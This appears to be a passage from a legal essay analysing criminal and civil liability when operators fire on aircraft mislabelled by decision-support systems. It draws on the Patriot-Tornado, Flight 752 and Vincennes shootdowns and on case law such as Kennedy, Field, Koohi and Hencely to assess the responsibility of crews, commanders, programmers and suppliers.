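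A label also changes how a defendant proves that he was honest. Defenders of the English test say that jurors can treat an unreasonable belief as evidence that the defendant is lying. That works for a man who claims that a child with an ice cream looked like a gunman, but it works badly for an operator whose system recorded that it displayed the word "missile". The record makes his honesty believable even if he ignored every sign that the label was wrong. Under the honest-belief test, almost anyone who did what the screen suggested would be acquitted in such cases, which makes the dissenters' worry about gross negligence harder to dismiss.

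### The Patriot crew of 2003 under each test

American soldiers answer to military law, and the United States is not a party to the Rome Statute or the European Convention. The four standards are still useful for comparison.

Under the Model Penal Code and the Rome Statute, however, self-defence means defence against unlawful force, and an enemy soldier who fires at a military target in wartime normally breaks no law. A crew that destroyed a real Iraqi missile would therefore rely mainly on the right to fight that the law of war gives soldiers. A mistaken crew would claim to have believed it was exercising that right, so a court would face much the same questions about the crew's belief as in a self-defence case.

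Under English law, the crew would have no case to answer for murder, because they thought they were shooting at a missile. They could be convicted of manslaughter only if they had been grossly negligent, which is hard to argue when they followed their training and rules of engagement in acting on a label that nothing on their screen contradicted.

Under the Model Penal Code, prosecutors would look for something that the crew carelessly failed to find out. The most obvious example is the wider air picture at battalion headquarters, which the crew could get only through a relayed radio call. But they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early, so a reasonable crew might well not have called. A conviction is even less likely because the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

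The Rome Statute would not apply to the shot, because the crew did not intend to attack a protected person. The European Convention gives the most distinctive result. Judges following McCann would probably find that the crew honestly held their belief and had good reasons for it. They would then examine the broad classification criteria, the missing communications and the lack of training for false alarms, which resemble the failure in Gibraltar to allow for error.

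The standards therefore give the same result for this crew but differ on whether the state did wrong. Their results for the shooter differ only when he has been careless. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical crew that honestly believed the same label but carelessly overlooked a fault warning.

| Standard | The crew as they were | A crew that overlooked a fault warning |
|---|---|---|
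| English criminal law | Not guilty | Not guilty of murder. Guilty of manslaughter only if the negligence was gross, and perhaps not even then if honest belief is a complete answer. |
| Model Penal Code | Not guilty | Negligent homicide, or manslaughter if they noticed the warning and disregarded it. |
| Rome Statute | No crime | No crime, because they still had no intention to attack protected people. |
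| European Convention | No violation in the crew's own actions, but possibly one in the state's planning | Possibly a violation in planning. Weak reasons would count mainly as evidence that the belief was not honest. |

The second column shows an odd result if honest self-defence rules out manslaughter in England, as the prosecutor in the de Menezes case thought. An operator who carelessly believes he is killing enemy airmen would then have a complete defence. One who carelessly believes he is destroying an empty missile does not intend force against anyone, so it is less clear that his plea counts as self-defence, and he might be open to a manslaughter charge. That would treat him more harshly because he thought he was killing nobody. A court would probably avoid this by letting him rely on the danger he believed he faced.

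### When reliance on a label is reasonable

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* defines a reasonable belief as one that a person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding. To apply that definition to a belief based on a system's label, a court needs to know what the operator had learned about the system and what he could have checked.

A known error rate is the best starting point if it is the rate for tracks like the one the operator fired on. Suppose a system labelled 100 tracks "missile" in trials, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Suppose also that only four of the 100 were descending towards a friendly airfield, and that both aircraft were among those four. The label was then wrong for half of the descending tracks. An operator who knew only the overall error rate of 2% could reasonably trust the label. One who had seen the breakdown would have to explain why he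 ignored it, because two errors in four tracks are a reason for caution, even though four tracks are too few to establish a rate.

Under the Model Penal Code, if the defender noticed a sign that contradicted the system's label and disregarded it, that is evidence of recklessness, but if he missed the sign, that is at most evidence of negligence. A court should also ask whether the sign would have meant anything to him. The de Menezes surveillance log showed an unidentified man, but the officers who fired were not reading the log.

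The time available affects what a careful person would have done. The Independent Police Complaints Commission gave great weight to how little time the officers at Stockwell had to decide, which was five to ten seconds at best. A Patriot crew with a minute has longer, but may spend much of it interrogating the track and preparing to fire. Under section 3.09, however, the relevant period can begin well before the alarm.

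A defendant's training can help or harm his case. The coroner in the de Menezes case held that a tribunal may take account of a defendant's training and operational briefings. Instructions to trust the system therefore help an operator in court, but if he learned that it mistakes certain aircraft for missiles, a court will expect more of him than of a layman. Training can also help the soldier but count against the state, as the SAS's training did in McCann.

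### Flight 752: an unauthorised shot and a disputed trial

The operator who fired on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020 has a weaker claim than the Patriot crew to have been misled by a machine. The software in Kuwait classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas the operator in Tehran classified the aircraft himself, relying on a bearing that was false because his own unit had failed to realign its launcher.

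The operator had some reason to expect an attack. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for a counterattack. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The operator fired a second missile about half a minute after the first.

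If this account is true, the English test and the Rome Statute would protect him from the gravest charges, because he did not intend to kill anyone aboard an airliner. Under the Model Penal Code he would face a serious risk of conviction, because his launcher was misaligned, a busy international airport was open nearby, and the aircraft was climbing away from it like any other departure.

He also reportedly fired without the required clearance, after failing to get a message through to his superiors. The Patriot crew broke no such rule. A person does not need permission to defend himself, so the operator's lack of clearance does not by itself defeat a plea of self-defence, but it is strong evidence of carelessness. Armies require clearance so that someone with a wider view can catch a mistake, and an operator who knows his message has failed knows that nobody has checked for one.

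In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces. The commander of the launcher, whom the Iranian judiciary blamed for firing without permission, received the longest sentence, reported as either 10 or 13 years. The other nine received between one and three years. These punishments were heavier than anyone faced over the Tornado, the Vincennes or de Menezes, but they fell mainly on the launcher's commander.

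Many of the victims' relatives rejected the trial as a sham that protected senior officials. They had reason to distrust the official account, since Iran had denied for three days that it shot down the aircraft. In 2021 an Ontario court, in a case brought by relatives, found it more likely than not that the missile fire was intentional, though Iran did not appear in court to contest the evidence. A month later the Canadian government's forensic team reported finding no evidence of premeditation, but blamed Iranian authorities for recklessly keeping the airspace open.

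Under all four standards, the outcome depends first on whether the operator was honestly mistaken. If he or a superior knew that the aircraft was an airliner, there was no mistake to excuse and the killings were murder. For the Vincennes, investigators could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's tapes. Iran, whose account the victims' relatives dispute, holds the corresponding evidence for Flight 752, including the launcher's data and any recording of the operator's failed message.

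## The responsibility of commanders, designers and suppliers

A court that acquits an operator because he honestly believed a false label has not decided whether the people who gave him the label are responsible. Their obvious defence is that only the operator fired, that he could have held his fire, and that his decision came after all of theirs. If his decision meant that he alone caused the deaths, their carelessness would not matter in law, however serious it was.

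### When a later choice breaks the chain

In law, an "intervening act" is a later act that ends an earlier person's causal responsibility. The but-for test cannot identify one, because the earlier conduct remains a but-for cause whatever anyone else does later. According to Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, a person who creates a dangerous situation is not normally criminally responsible for the result if somebody else, acting independently of him, makes a "free, deliberate, and informed" choice to take advantage of it.

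The law generally assumes that sane adults make their own decisions, so persuading or equipping someone to act does not count as causing him to act. The House of Lords adopted this principle in R v Kennedy (No 2) in 2007. Kennedy had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction and held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug himself.

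The Lords also recognised exceptions, which the Court of Appeal quotes in *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), including duress, necessity, deception and mistake. A misled operator plainly comes under mistake, because he decided to destroy a missile but destroyed an aircraft with people in it. He also did not mean to exploit anybody's error, since he did not know there was one.

A supplier could argue that operators fire knowing the risk, because they know that labels are sometimes false. This is a better reply than repeating that the operator pressed the button. The man in Kennedy knew that heroin is dangerous, but not that this particular dose would kill him, and that was enough for his decision to count as informed.

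The main issue in the Field case was how much a person must know. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky that Field had given him and Dalmane, a prescribed sedative. At Field's murder trial, the judge told jurors that they could treat giving the whisky as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. Appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

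In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the conviction. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and there was no evidence that he drank it because he was counting on Field's help. But the judges accepted that a hidden dose of Dalmane would have changed the outcome, because the sedative would have made the whisky much more dangerous and his decision to drink it would not have been fully informed.

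The prosecution appealed, and the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026) lists whether to reconsider *Kennedy* among the issues for a hearing in October. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* reports that the justices ruled the trial judge's directions wrong in law. Lord Leggatt said that a drink's effects do not depend on the intentions of the person who pours it.

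A false label resembles the hidden sedative. To make an informed choice, an operator needs to know about anything that makes firing much more dangerous than it appears, but not why a supplier made the criteria for "missile" so broad, even if the reason was to win a contract. The Patriot crew no doubt knew that computers make mistakes, but they had no way of knowing that a friendly aircraft could meet the criteria just by starting its descent. If an operator had seen the error rate for descending aircraft and fired on one without checking, the supplier's argument would be much stronger.

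### Return fire

Even a well-informed operator may not have made a free choice. In the 1983 Court of Appeal case R v Pagett, the defendant fired a shotgun at police officers while holding a sixteen-year-old girl in front of him as a shield. The officers fired back and killed her, and Pagett was guilty of her manslaughter. The court held that neither a reasonable act of self-preservation nor a reasonable act done in performance of a legal duty breaks the chain of causation if the defendant's own act caused it.

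Both points apply to a battery crew, who fire to save themselves and because their orders require them to defend their unit. But Pagett created a real danger by committing a crime, whereas an engineer whose criteria are too broad creates only the appearance of danger, through work that was lawful and may have been careful. The case therefore helps a prosecutor show that the engineer contributed to the deaths, but not that she was at fault.

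English judges have disagreed about how free a choice must be to break the chain of causation. In *R v Wallace*, a woman threw sulphuric acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in unbearable pain. He later died by lawful euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge held that the man's request and the doctors' actions had broken the chain. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2018, and scholars including Andrew Simester have objected that its decision departed from *Kennedy*. Designers would gain little if these critics prevailed, because the operator's choice would still rest on a mistake.

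### Innocent agents

An older doctrine covers people who deliberately exploit someone else's ignorance. In R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, and the boy was her innocent agent.

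An engineer who caused the software to label a particular friendly flight a "missile", so that a battery would shoot it down, would be a murderer in the same way. The Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through somebody else, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists this form of responsibility alongside instigation, aiding and abetting, and superior responsibility.

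The doctrine rarely helps convict careless people, because the person in the background must have the state of mind the crime requires. Someone who approves a bad label by mistake is not using the crew to kill anybody. To convict him, prosecutors would need an offence based on his own carelessness, such as gross negligence manslaughter in England or negligent homicide under the Model Penal Code.

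### The officer who wrote the rules and the training

Officers who write rules of engagement have to protect both their own troops and the friendly forces and civilians those troops might shoot by mistake. The rules in the Tornado case did little to protect friendly forces and civilians, and training crews to trust the system weakened that protection further.

A prosecutor would have to show that the officer could have foreseen a mistaken shot. The planners' procedures for aircraft flying without IFF would help, because they show that somebody had foreseen that a friendly aircraft might fail to answer. The officer could reply that those procedures were the safeguard, and that he could not have known the Tornado's equipment would fail without warning its crew. He could also say that stricter rules would have exposed the battery to real missiles.

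That reply would probably defeat a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, but it might not defeat a lesser military charge. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, which can consist of ordinary neglect and need not cause a death. For an officer who failed to prepare crews for false alarms, this charge fits better than homicide, because the court can decide whether he did his job without working out what a better-trained crew would have done in that one minute.

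### Command responsibility

The best-known legal doctrine about commanders is command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute. It makes a military commander responsible for crimes that forces under his effective control commit because he failed to control them properly. He is responsible only if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

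The "should have known" standard applies only to crimes committed by a commander's subordinates, although it resembles negligence. It would not cover a commander who ignored reports of false labels if his crew then honestly mistook an airliner for a missile, because the crew would have committed no war crime for which he could be responsible. The Tornado case would present a further obstacle, because the dead were friendly airmen and not civilians.

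The International Criminal Court's warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant show why the underlying crime matters. They allege that the two men were responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) notes that judges would have to assess whether particular attacks violated the principle of distinction, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Civilian superiors also have more protection than military commanders, because they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

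A commander could instead be responsible for his own orders. Suppose he knows that a system labels every aircraft leaving a certain civilian airport "missile", and he orders crews to fire on everything with that label. He knows that in the ordinary course of events they will kill civilians, and under the Statute this knowledge can count as intent. If one label in fifty is false, he knows only that there is a risk of killing civilians. Judges at the Court have generally required near certainty, so a risk of that size would not be enough.

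### The official who approved the classification criteria

The official who approves the criteria decides how many friendly aircraft the system will mislabel in order to catch more missiles. He has a duty to know the relevant facts when he makes that trade-off, including how many missiles and friendly flights the force should expect.

In this invented example, a force expects 20 enemy missiles and 40,000 friendly flights. Broad criteria miss 1% of missiles and mislabel 20 in every 10,000 flights as missiles, while narrow criteria miss 3% and mislabel 2 in every 10,000. Each missed missile kills ten people. Crews fire on one in ten mislabelled flights, and each of those shots kills two people.

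| Expected deaths | Broad criteria | Narrow criteria |
|---|---|---|
| From missed missiles | 2 | 6 |
| From mistaken shots | 16 | 1.6 |
| Total | 18 | 7.6 |

A battery commander who thought only of his own crew would choose the broad criteria, because the extra deaths would be among aircrew, while an official responsible for everyone would choose the narrow ones. But if the force expected 400 missiles, the official should also choose the broad criteria, which would lead to 56 deaths, compared with about 122 under the narrow ones.

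Broad criteria are not negligent in themselves. The Patriot's criteria may have been sensible for a system that might have to fight anywhere, though the RAF Board thought them too broad for Iraq. If the Board was right, the person most at fault may be whoever could have narrowed the criteria for the campaign but did not, assuming that was someone's job.

Under English law, an official might be able to use his failure to ask about false labels as a defence. In R v Rose (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter because what she actually knew did not reveal a serious and obvious risk of death. It refused to consider what she would have known if she had done the examination properly. An official who never ordered tests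 could likewise argue that he had no results showing such a risk. His argument would be weaker than hers, because he could see without tests that friendly aircraft might meet very broad criteria for missiles.

### The programmer

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, examines when programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons could be criminally responsible for harm. She concentrates on whether the programmer caused the harm. The basic test is whether the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk, and whether that risk fell within their "functional obligations", meaning the tasks they were meant to perform.

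If a badly designed algorithm causes a system to misidentify an object, Bo thinks the programmer could be responsible. She is more doubtful about errors in data that other people labelled, because the programmer may have had no way to foresee them. Failures of communication between vehicles are outside his control. His responsibility for the results of hacking depends on whether he should have foreseen the attack and built safeguards against it. With software that learns, a court would have to ask whether he could have foreseen the specific risk or whether it arose from an unforeseeable interaction with the environment.

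On this test, programmers of a system like the Patriot are in a worse position than programmers of learning systems, because written criteria can be read and tested before anyone relies on them. But a programmer may only have coded criteria that an official gave him. In that case, he had to code them correctly and report what the tests showed. If he did both, the official, not the programmer, must explain why the criteria were so broad.

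Bo argues that the programmer's functional obligations do not include the display through which a person supervises a machine. This makes sense if "programmer" means the author of the algorithm, and she acknowledges that the word simplifies a process involving data labellers, component makers and many others. For a decision-support system, though, the display is most of the product. Her test should also cover whoever designed the large screens on the Vincennes.

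She also notes that a bystander's unforeseeable behaviour, such as a pedestrian slipping into the road, can break the causal link between a programmer and a death. A supplier would struggle to argue that an operator's decision to fire breaks the link in the same way, because the label exists to guide that decision and it is easy to foresee that the operator will act on it.

Prosecutors have so far tended to pursue users. In March 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, who was allegedly streaming television on her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver and ended their investigation of Uber. She was allegedly inattentive, whereas the Patriot crew were watching their screen and acted on what it showed.

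Even a programmer who controlled the risk would seldom be guilty of a war crime, because careless coding does not involve the necessary intent or knowledge. Prosecution under national laws on negligent killing is more realistic.

### The company that supplies and updates the system

A supplier's duties continue after delivery, because it may see a pattern of errors that no single customer can. With the Gettysburg's IFF problem, for example, anyone who received fault reports from every affected ship could have known more than any of the captains did. If a supplier's executives learned that an update was producing false "missile" labels and told nobody, their conduct could amount to gross negligence or recklessness rather than ordinary carelessness.

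Suppliers would usually argue in their defence that the customer set the requirements, tested the product and decided where to use it. This defence is good if the supplier disclosed the error rates but poor if it withheld them, because the customer then approved a product it did not understand.

*Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), published in October on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable as accomplices under the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so the defendants would be executives and engineers, not the company. Under Article 25(3)(c), an accomplice must assist "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An executive who sells software to make money can argue that he had no such purpose, even if he suspected what the buyer would do with it.

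Article 25(3)(d) is somewhat easier to satisfy. It covers someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and it is enough that the contributor knows the group intends to commit that crime. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the supplier knew. The clearest historical case is that of Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. A British military court sentenced him to death in 1946 after the prosecution argued that he knew the camp was using the gas to kill people.

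Some technology companies could cite their terms of use in their defence. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) reports that OpenAI stated that its systems should not directly facilitate lethal targeting, but warns that companies can revise such limits. Such a ban is evidence that the company did not mean to assist an attack, unless it knew that the customer was ignoring the ban. The maker of an air-defence system cannot make this argument, because its product is designed to identify targets.

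A greater obstacle in cases of mistaken self-defence is that no one can be an accomplice unless someone else commits a crime. In the English case of Kennedy, the man who injected himself had committed no offence, so Kennedy could not be guilty of helping him to commit one. If the crew's honest mistake means that they committed no war crime, the supplier cannot be their accomplice either. Tesch knew about deliberate murder, whereas a supplier who knows that its labels are unreliable knows only that accidents may happen.

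This limits what reform of these doctrines could achieve. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that the military use of decision-support systems is opening a dangerous gap in accountability. Others have proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, but Scharf and Bazzy would prefer judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability. Even if judges relaxed what a commander or supplier has to know, neither doctrine would cover a mistaken shot unless judges also treated the shot as a crime. They might do that when a crew fired recklessly, but it would be much harder to defend treating a careful crew as war criminals in order to hold their supplier liable.

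### Many hands

Political theorists call a related difficulty the problem of many hands, after a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. When many officials contribute to a harm, each may have done too little wrong to deserve punishment. The Tornado case looks like an example. The Board found eight contributory factors, and the people behind each could say that the accident would not have happened without the other seven.

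The objection combines two claims. The first, that each person's causal contribution was too small, is weak because contributions do not shrink as they become more numerous. If every factor was necessary, each has degree of responsibility 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and English law requires only a more than minimal contribution. The second claim, that each person's fault was too small, can be true. Someone who approves slightly broad criteria, expecting good communications, may be only slightly careless, and so may a colleague who sends out a battery without its communications links, expecting good criteria.

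The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found fault at every level of the company, from the crew to the board. But the manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990, because the company could be guilty only if an individual senior enough to represent it was guilty too. As in the de Menezes case, prosecutors could not add together the failings of several people.

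Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A court can now convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. But the Act exempts the Ministry of Defence for operations in which its forces face attack, the kind in which a battery fires in self-defence. Suppliers do not share that exemption, though the Act mainly covers deaths in the United Kingdom.

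Some writers think it is a mistake to look for one sufficiently guilty person. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo argues that errors in war involving autonomous weapons probably come from a series of linked errors by humans and machines. She wants accountability for the errors of the whole system of people and technology. Her account of linked errors fits the Tornado shooting well, but a system cannot serve a sentence or resign, so somebody still has to decide which people to hold accountable.

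In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) treats collective responsibility as the joint responsibility of individuals who act together, not of a separate group mind. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller considers all of them jointly responsible for killing the man.

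Miller's example ends with the death of an actual terrorist. Suppose instead that the analysts misread the video and the man was planting a tree. The participants are still jointly responsible for the killing, but not necessarily equally to blame. The analysts may have been careless, while the operator may have had no reason to doubt them. Joint responsibility means that none of them can dismiss the death as someone else's concern, but it does not give a court grounds to punish those who were careful.

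It is also less clear that an engineer who wrote criteria years earlier acted together with a crew she never met. Miller counts designers and manufacturers of unpredictable autonomous weapons among those responsible if they knew, or should have known, how dangerous the weapons might be. He concludes that there is no moral gap in responsibility for these weapons, even if there is a legal one. For advisory systems, that conclusion holds where someone took an unreasonable risk, but not where everyone took reasonable care and an unforeseeable combination of faults killed people anyway.

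His account of institutional responsibility, which a person has because of his role, is more useful in practice. Institutions can design roles and their duties in advance, then discipline or prosecute anyone who fails in them. An air force could make one named officer responsible for knowing how often a battery will mislabel friendly aircraft, given its criteria, training and missing equipment. He could not plead that each fault was small, because his job would be to assess their combined effect. Vice Admiral Wikoff acknowledged a duty of this kind when he admitted his own failure over the Gettysburg.

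Such an officer might become another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system he had no power to change. His superiors could fairly hold him responsible only if they gave him the test results and fault reports, and the authority to keep a battery from deploying until it had its IFF codes and a working link to headquarters.

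## Compensation and the responsibility of states

Disciplining a negligent officer does not compensate the families of the dead, who need a civil claim for that. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 brought such claims in the United States against the government and the companies that built Aegis. The judges dismissed the claims without considering whether the crew or the system had been at fault.

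### A case the court could hear but not decide

The leading decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of the passengers argued that the United States had operated the Vincennes negligently and that the manufacturers had designed its Aegis system badly. They held both partly responsible for the crew's mistaking an airliner for an F-14.

The defendants replied that the case raised a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had already accepted this argument in *Nejad v. United States* (1989), in which relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 contractors. The relatives said they were challenging only the Navy's carelessness in carrying out the President's decision to send warships to the Gulf, not the decision itself. The judge held that the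 Constitution entrusts both the decision and its execution to the President and his subordinates, and that courts have no standard for deciding how much care is reasonable in combat.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed because judges often hear claims about the negligent operation of naval vessels and can review military actions even in wartime. In 1900 the Supreme Court had held that the Navy must return two Spanish fishing boats it seized during the Spanish-American War. The relatives of the dead were also asking only for money, which a court can award without telling the Navy how to fight.

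The plaintiffs still had to show that the government had agreed to be sued. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, but excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges pointed out that it had not declared war in Korea or Vietnam either, and they read "time of war" to cover any significant armed conflict that the government deliberately enters. They found the same exception implied in a separate statute on public vessels, so the claim against the government failed.

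The manufacturers could not rely on the government's immunity, but the court held that federal law barred the claims against them too. It reasoned that one purpose of the exception is to recognise that in wartime encounters nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs authorised force. Without that duty, the manufacturers could not be liable for negligence, even if their design was poor.

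In applying this rule, the judges noted that the airliner had taken off from a joint civil and military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had failed to tell the Vincennes that it was civilian. The last point is misleading because the airliner's transponder code was some evidence, though not proof, that it was civilian.

### Why no one tested the cause

The exception depends on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance". The judges said it would apply whether the crew had chosen the target wisely or foolishly, and even if they had shot down a civilian aircraft deliberately. Tracking and identifying an apparent threat is also a combatant activity, so the relatives could not avoid the exception by basing their claim on the identification instead of the missile launch.

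In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit added that the cause of the decision to fire, "proximate or otherwise", was irrelevant. The court would have reached the same judgment whether the cause was a false label from Aegis, a petty officer's misreading or a captain's haste. The relatives therefore had no chance to prove that a better system would have prevented the shot, and the manufacturers never had to argue that Captain Rogers would have fired anyway. Admiral Crowe and General Crist had disagreed on this question, and no court resolved it.

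The relatives might have lost a trial. Aegis had recorded the flight correctly, so they would have struggled to show that the computer had misled anyone. Their best argument would have been that the displays were poorly designed. They would then have had to prove that Rogers would have held fire with better displays, and Crowe would have been a strong witness against them.

### The reasons for the exception when the system is at fault

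The court gave three reasons, based on deterrence, fairness and punishment, for barring negligence claims arising from combat. It was thinking mainly of the crew, and the reasons are less persuasive when the fault lies in the software.

According to the argument from deterrence, the prospect of liability makes people careful, and Congress did not want sailors to be cautious when they needed to be bold. But an engineer writes classification criteria away from battle and may have years to test them. Making her more careful would not necessarily make any sailor hesitate.

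Liability could still distort her work. In the earlier example of broad and narrow criteria for labelling missiles, the broad criteria saved more lives when the force expected 400 enemy missiles. A supplier that had to pay for every mistaken shot, but not for missiles its system failed to detect, would have an incentive to choose the narrow criteria even then. The no-duty rule can create the opposite incentive. If soldiers can sue a supplier over a missed missile but the people its system mislabels cannot, broad criteria will reduce the supplier's liability even when they lead to more deaths overall. Deterrence therefore supports limiting liability, but not making a supplier liable to only one group.

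The court argued from fairness that war harms countless innocent people, and that it would make little sense to compensate only the few whom American forces hurt through negligence. This applies equally when the software was at fault, since a family whose son dies because of a false label has lost no more than one whose son dies in an intended attack. But the United States had already singled out the victims of Flight 655 by offering to pay their families. The argument also rests on the assumption that the victims are mostly enemy citizens, and the airmen in the Tornado were allies.

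Reluctance to punish is the weakest reason for barring claims in such a case. The judges doubted that many Americans would want to punish servicemen for acts taken to save their own lives. That reasoning does not cover an engineer or a company that was never in danger. It is a weak reason even for protecting the crew, because a claim under the Act is against the United States, so the government would pay.

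The ruling for the manufacturers therefore depends heavily on the idea that nobody owes a duty to the targets of authorised force. Judge Kleinfeld, who wrote a separate opinion, found it surprising that a warship should have to take reasonable care towards targets it is firing on. His point is convincing for an enemy fighter, but the passengers were targets only because the crew had misidentified their aircraft. If misidentifying people removes the duty to avoid misidentifying them, no victim of that mistake can ever complain of it. The court could reply that without this rule every claimant would say he had been hit by mistake, and judges would have to hold a trial to find out whether he had. That is a reason for immunity, but it does not show that someone designing a system to tell aircraft apart owes nothing to the people in them.

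### What the military ordered and what the supplier chose

Four years before the Ninth Circuit ruled, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) had created a different defence for contractors. A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, which made it useless under water. The Justices reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment means balancing technical, military and social considerations, and that the government is immune for such choices. If the manufacturer were liable for them, it would pass the cost on to the government or refuse to build what the government wanted.

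The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) sets out the resulting test. A supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the United States did not.

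Under this test, unlike the rule in the Flight 655 case, the source of a false label matters. If the Army approved detailed criteria for "missile" and the supplier coded them correctly, the supplier has a good defence. The defence fails if the software misapplied the criteria, because it then did not conform to the specification. It also fails if the supplier knew that descending aircraft would meet the criteria and did not tell the Army. The condition about warnings gives suppliers a reason to disclose the problems they know about but not to look for others, because a supplier that never tested for false labels may have nothing to disclose.

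Courts later had to decide how far the combatant-activities exception protected contractors who worked alongside the military. The Congressional Research Service counts five federal appeals courts that extended it to them in some form. Three, including the Fourth Circuit, protected contractors integrated into combatant activities under the military's command. The Second Circuit protected a contractor only if the military had specifically authorised or directed the action in question. Some trial judges refused to extend the exception at all, one reasoning that private contractors could not "bootstrap" the government's immunity.

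The Second Circuit's case concerned a contractor's air traffic controller in Kabul. He asked a cargo plane to delay landing for a passenger flight, and the cargo plane hit a mountain, killing all eight people aboard. The military had authorised the company to direct traffic but had not ordered the delay, so the claims could proceed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in 2023, supported the result on narrower grounds. It argued that the claims did not arise from combat, because the airport and both flights were civilian. A claim over air traffic control at a military base might have turned out differently.

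The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) rejected the Fourth Circuit's broad protection for contractors, 6–3. A Taliban operative employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a bomb there and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the explosion, sued the contractor Fluor for failing to supervise the man. The Army's investigation had held Fluor primarily responsible. The majority held that federal law does not block such a suit when the military neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. They repeated a 1988 example in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, so the manufacturer cannot say the government made it leave out a safety feature.

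A supplier of decision-support software could be in that manufacturer's position. If the contract required a certain missile detection rate but did not say how the display should show uncertainty, that part of the design would be the supplier's own choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) states that the decision also abrogated the tests used by the D.C. and Third Circuits, and that Congress could restore wider protection by law.

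It is less clear how much protection the makers of Aegis still have. The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with barring every design claim, including claims about features the Navy never asked for. But Hencely was an American soldier suing under state law, not someone the military had targeted, and a supplier could still argue that it owes no duty to targets. The decision does not affect the government's immunity. The Tornado airmen's families would face an additional obstacle if they sued the government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims arising in a foreign country.

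Justice Samuel Alito's dissent points out that Fluor planned to blame the Army, which could not be sued, and that the jury might have had to judge how the Army had weighed security against its strategy in Afghanistan. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might also have to pay all the compensatory damages even if the Army shared the fault. A software supplier would similarly blame the crew's training or argue that the crew would have fired without the label. Jurors would need the system's criteria, test results and logs, which the government might withhold as state secrets. These difficulties are serious, but if courts dismissed every claim to avoid them, a careless supplier would never have to explain its conduct.

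### Flight 655 between states

The American rulings did not decide whether the United States had broken international law. The day after the shooting, President Reagan told Congress that the crew of the Vincennes had fired in self-defence at what they believed was a hostile military aircraft. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the government continued to call its use of force lawful and to hold Iran ultimately responsible.

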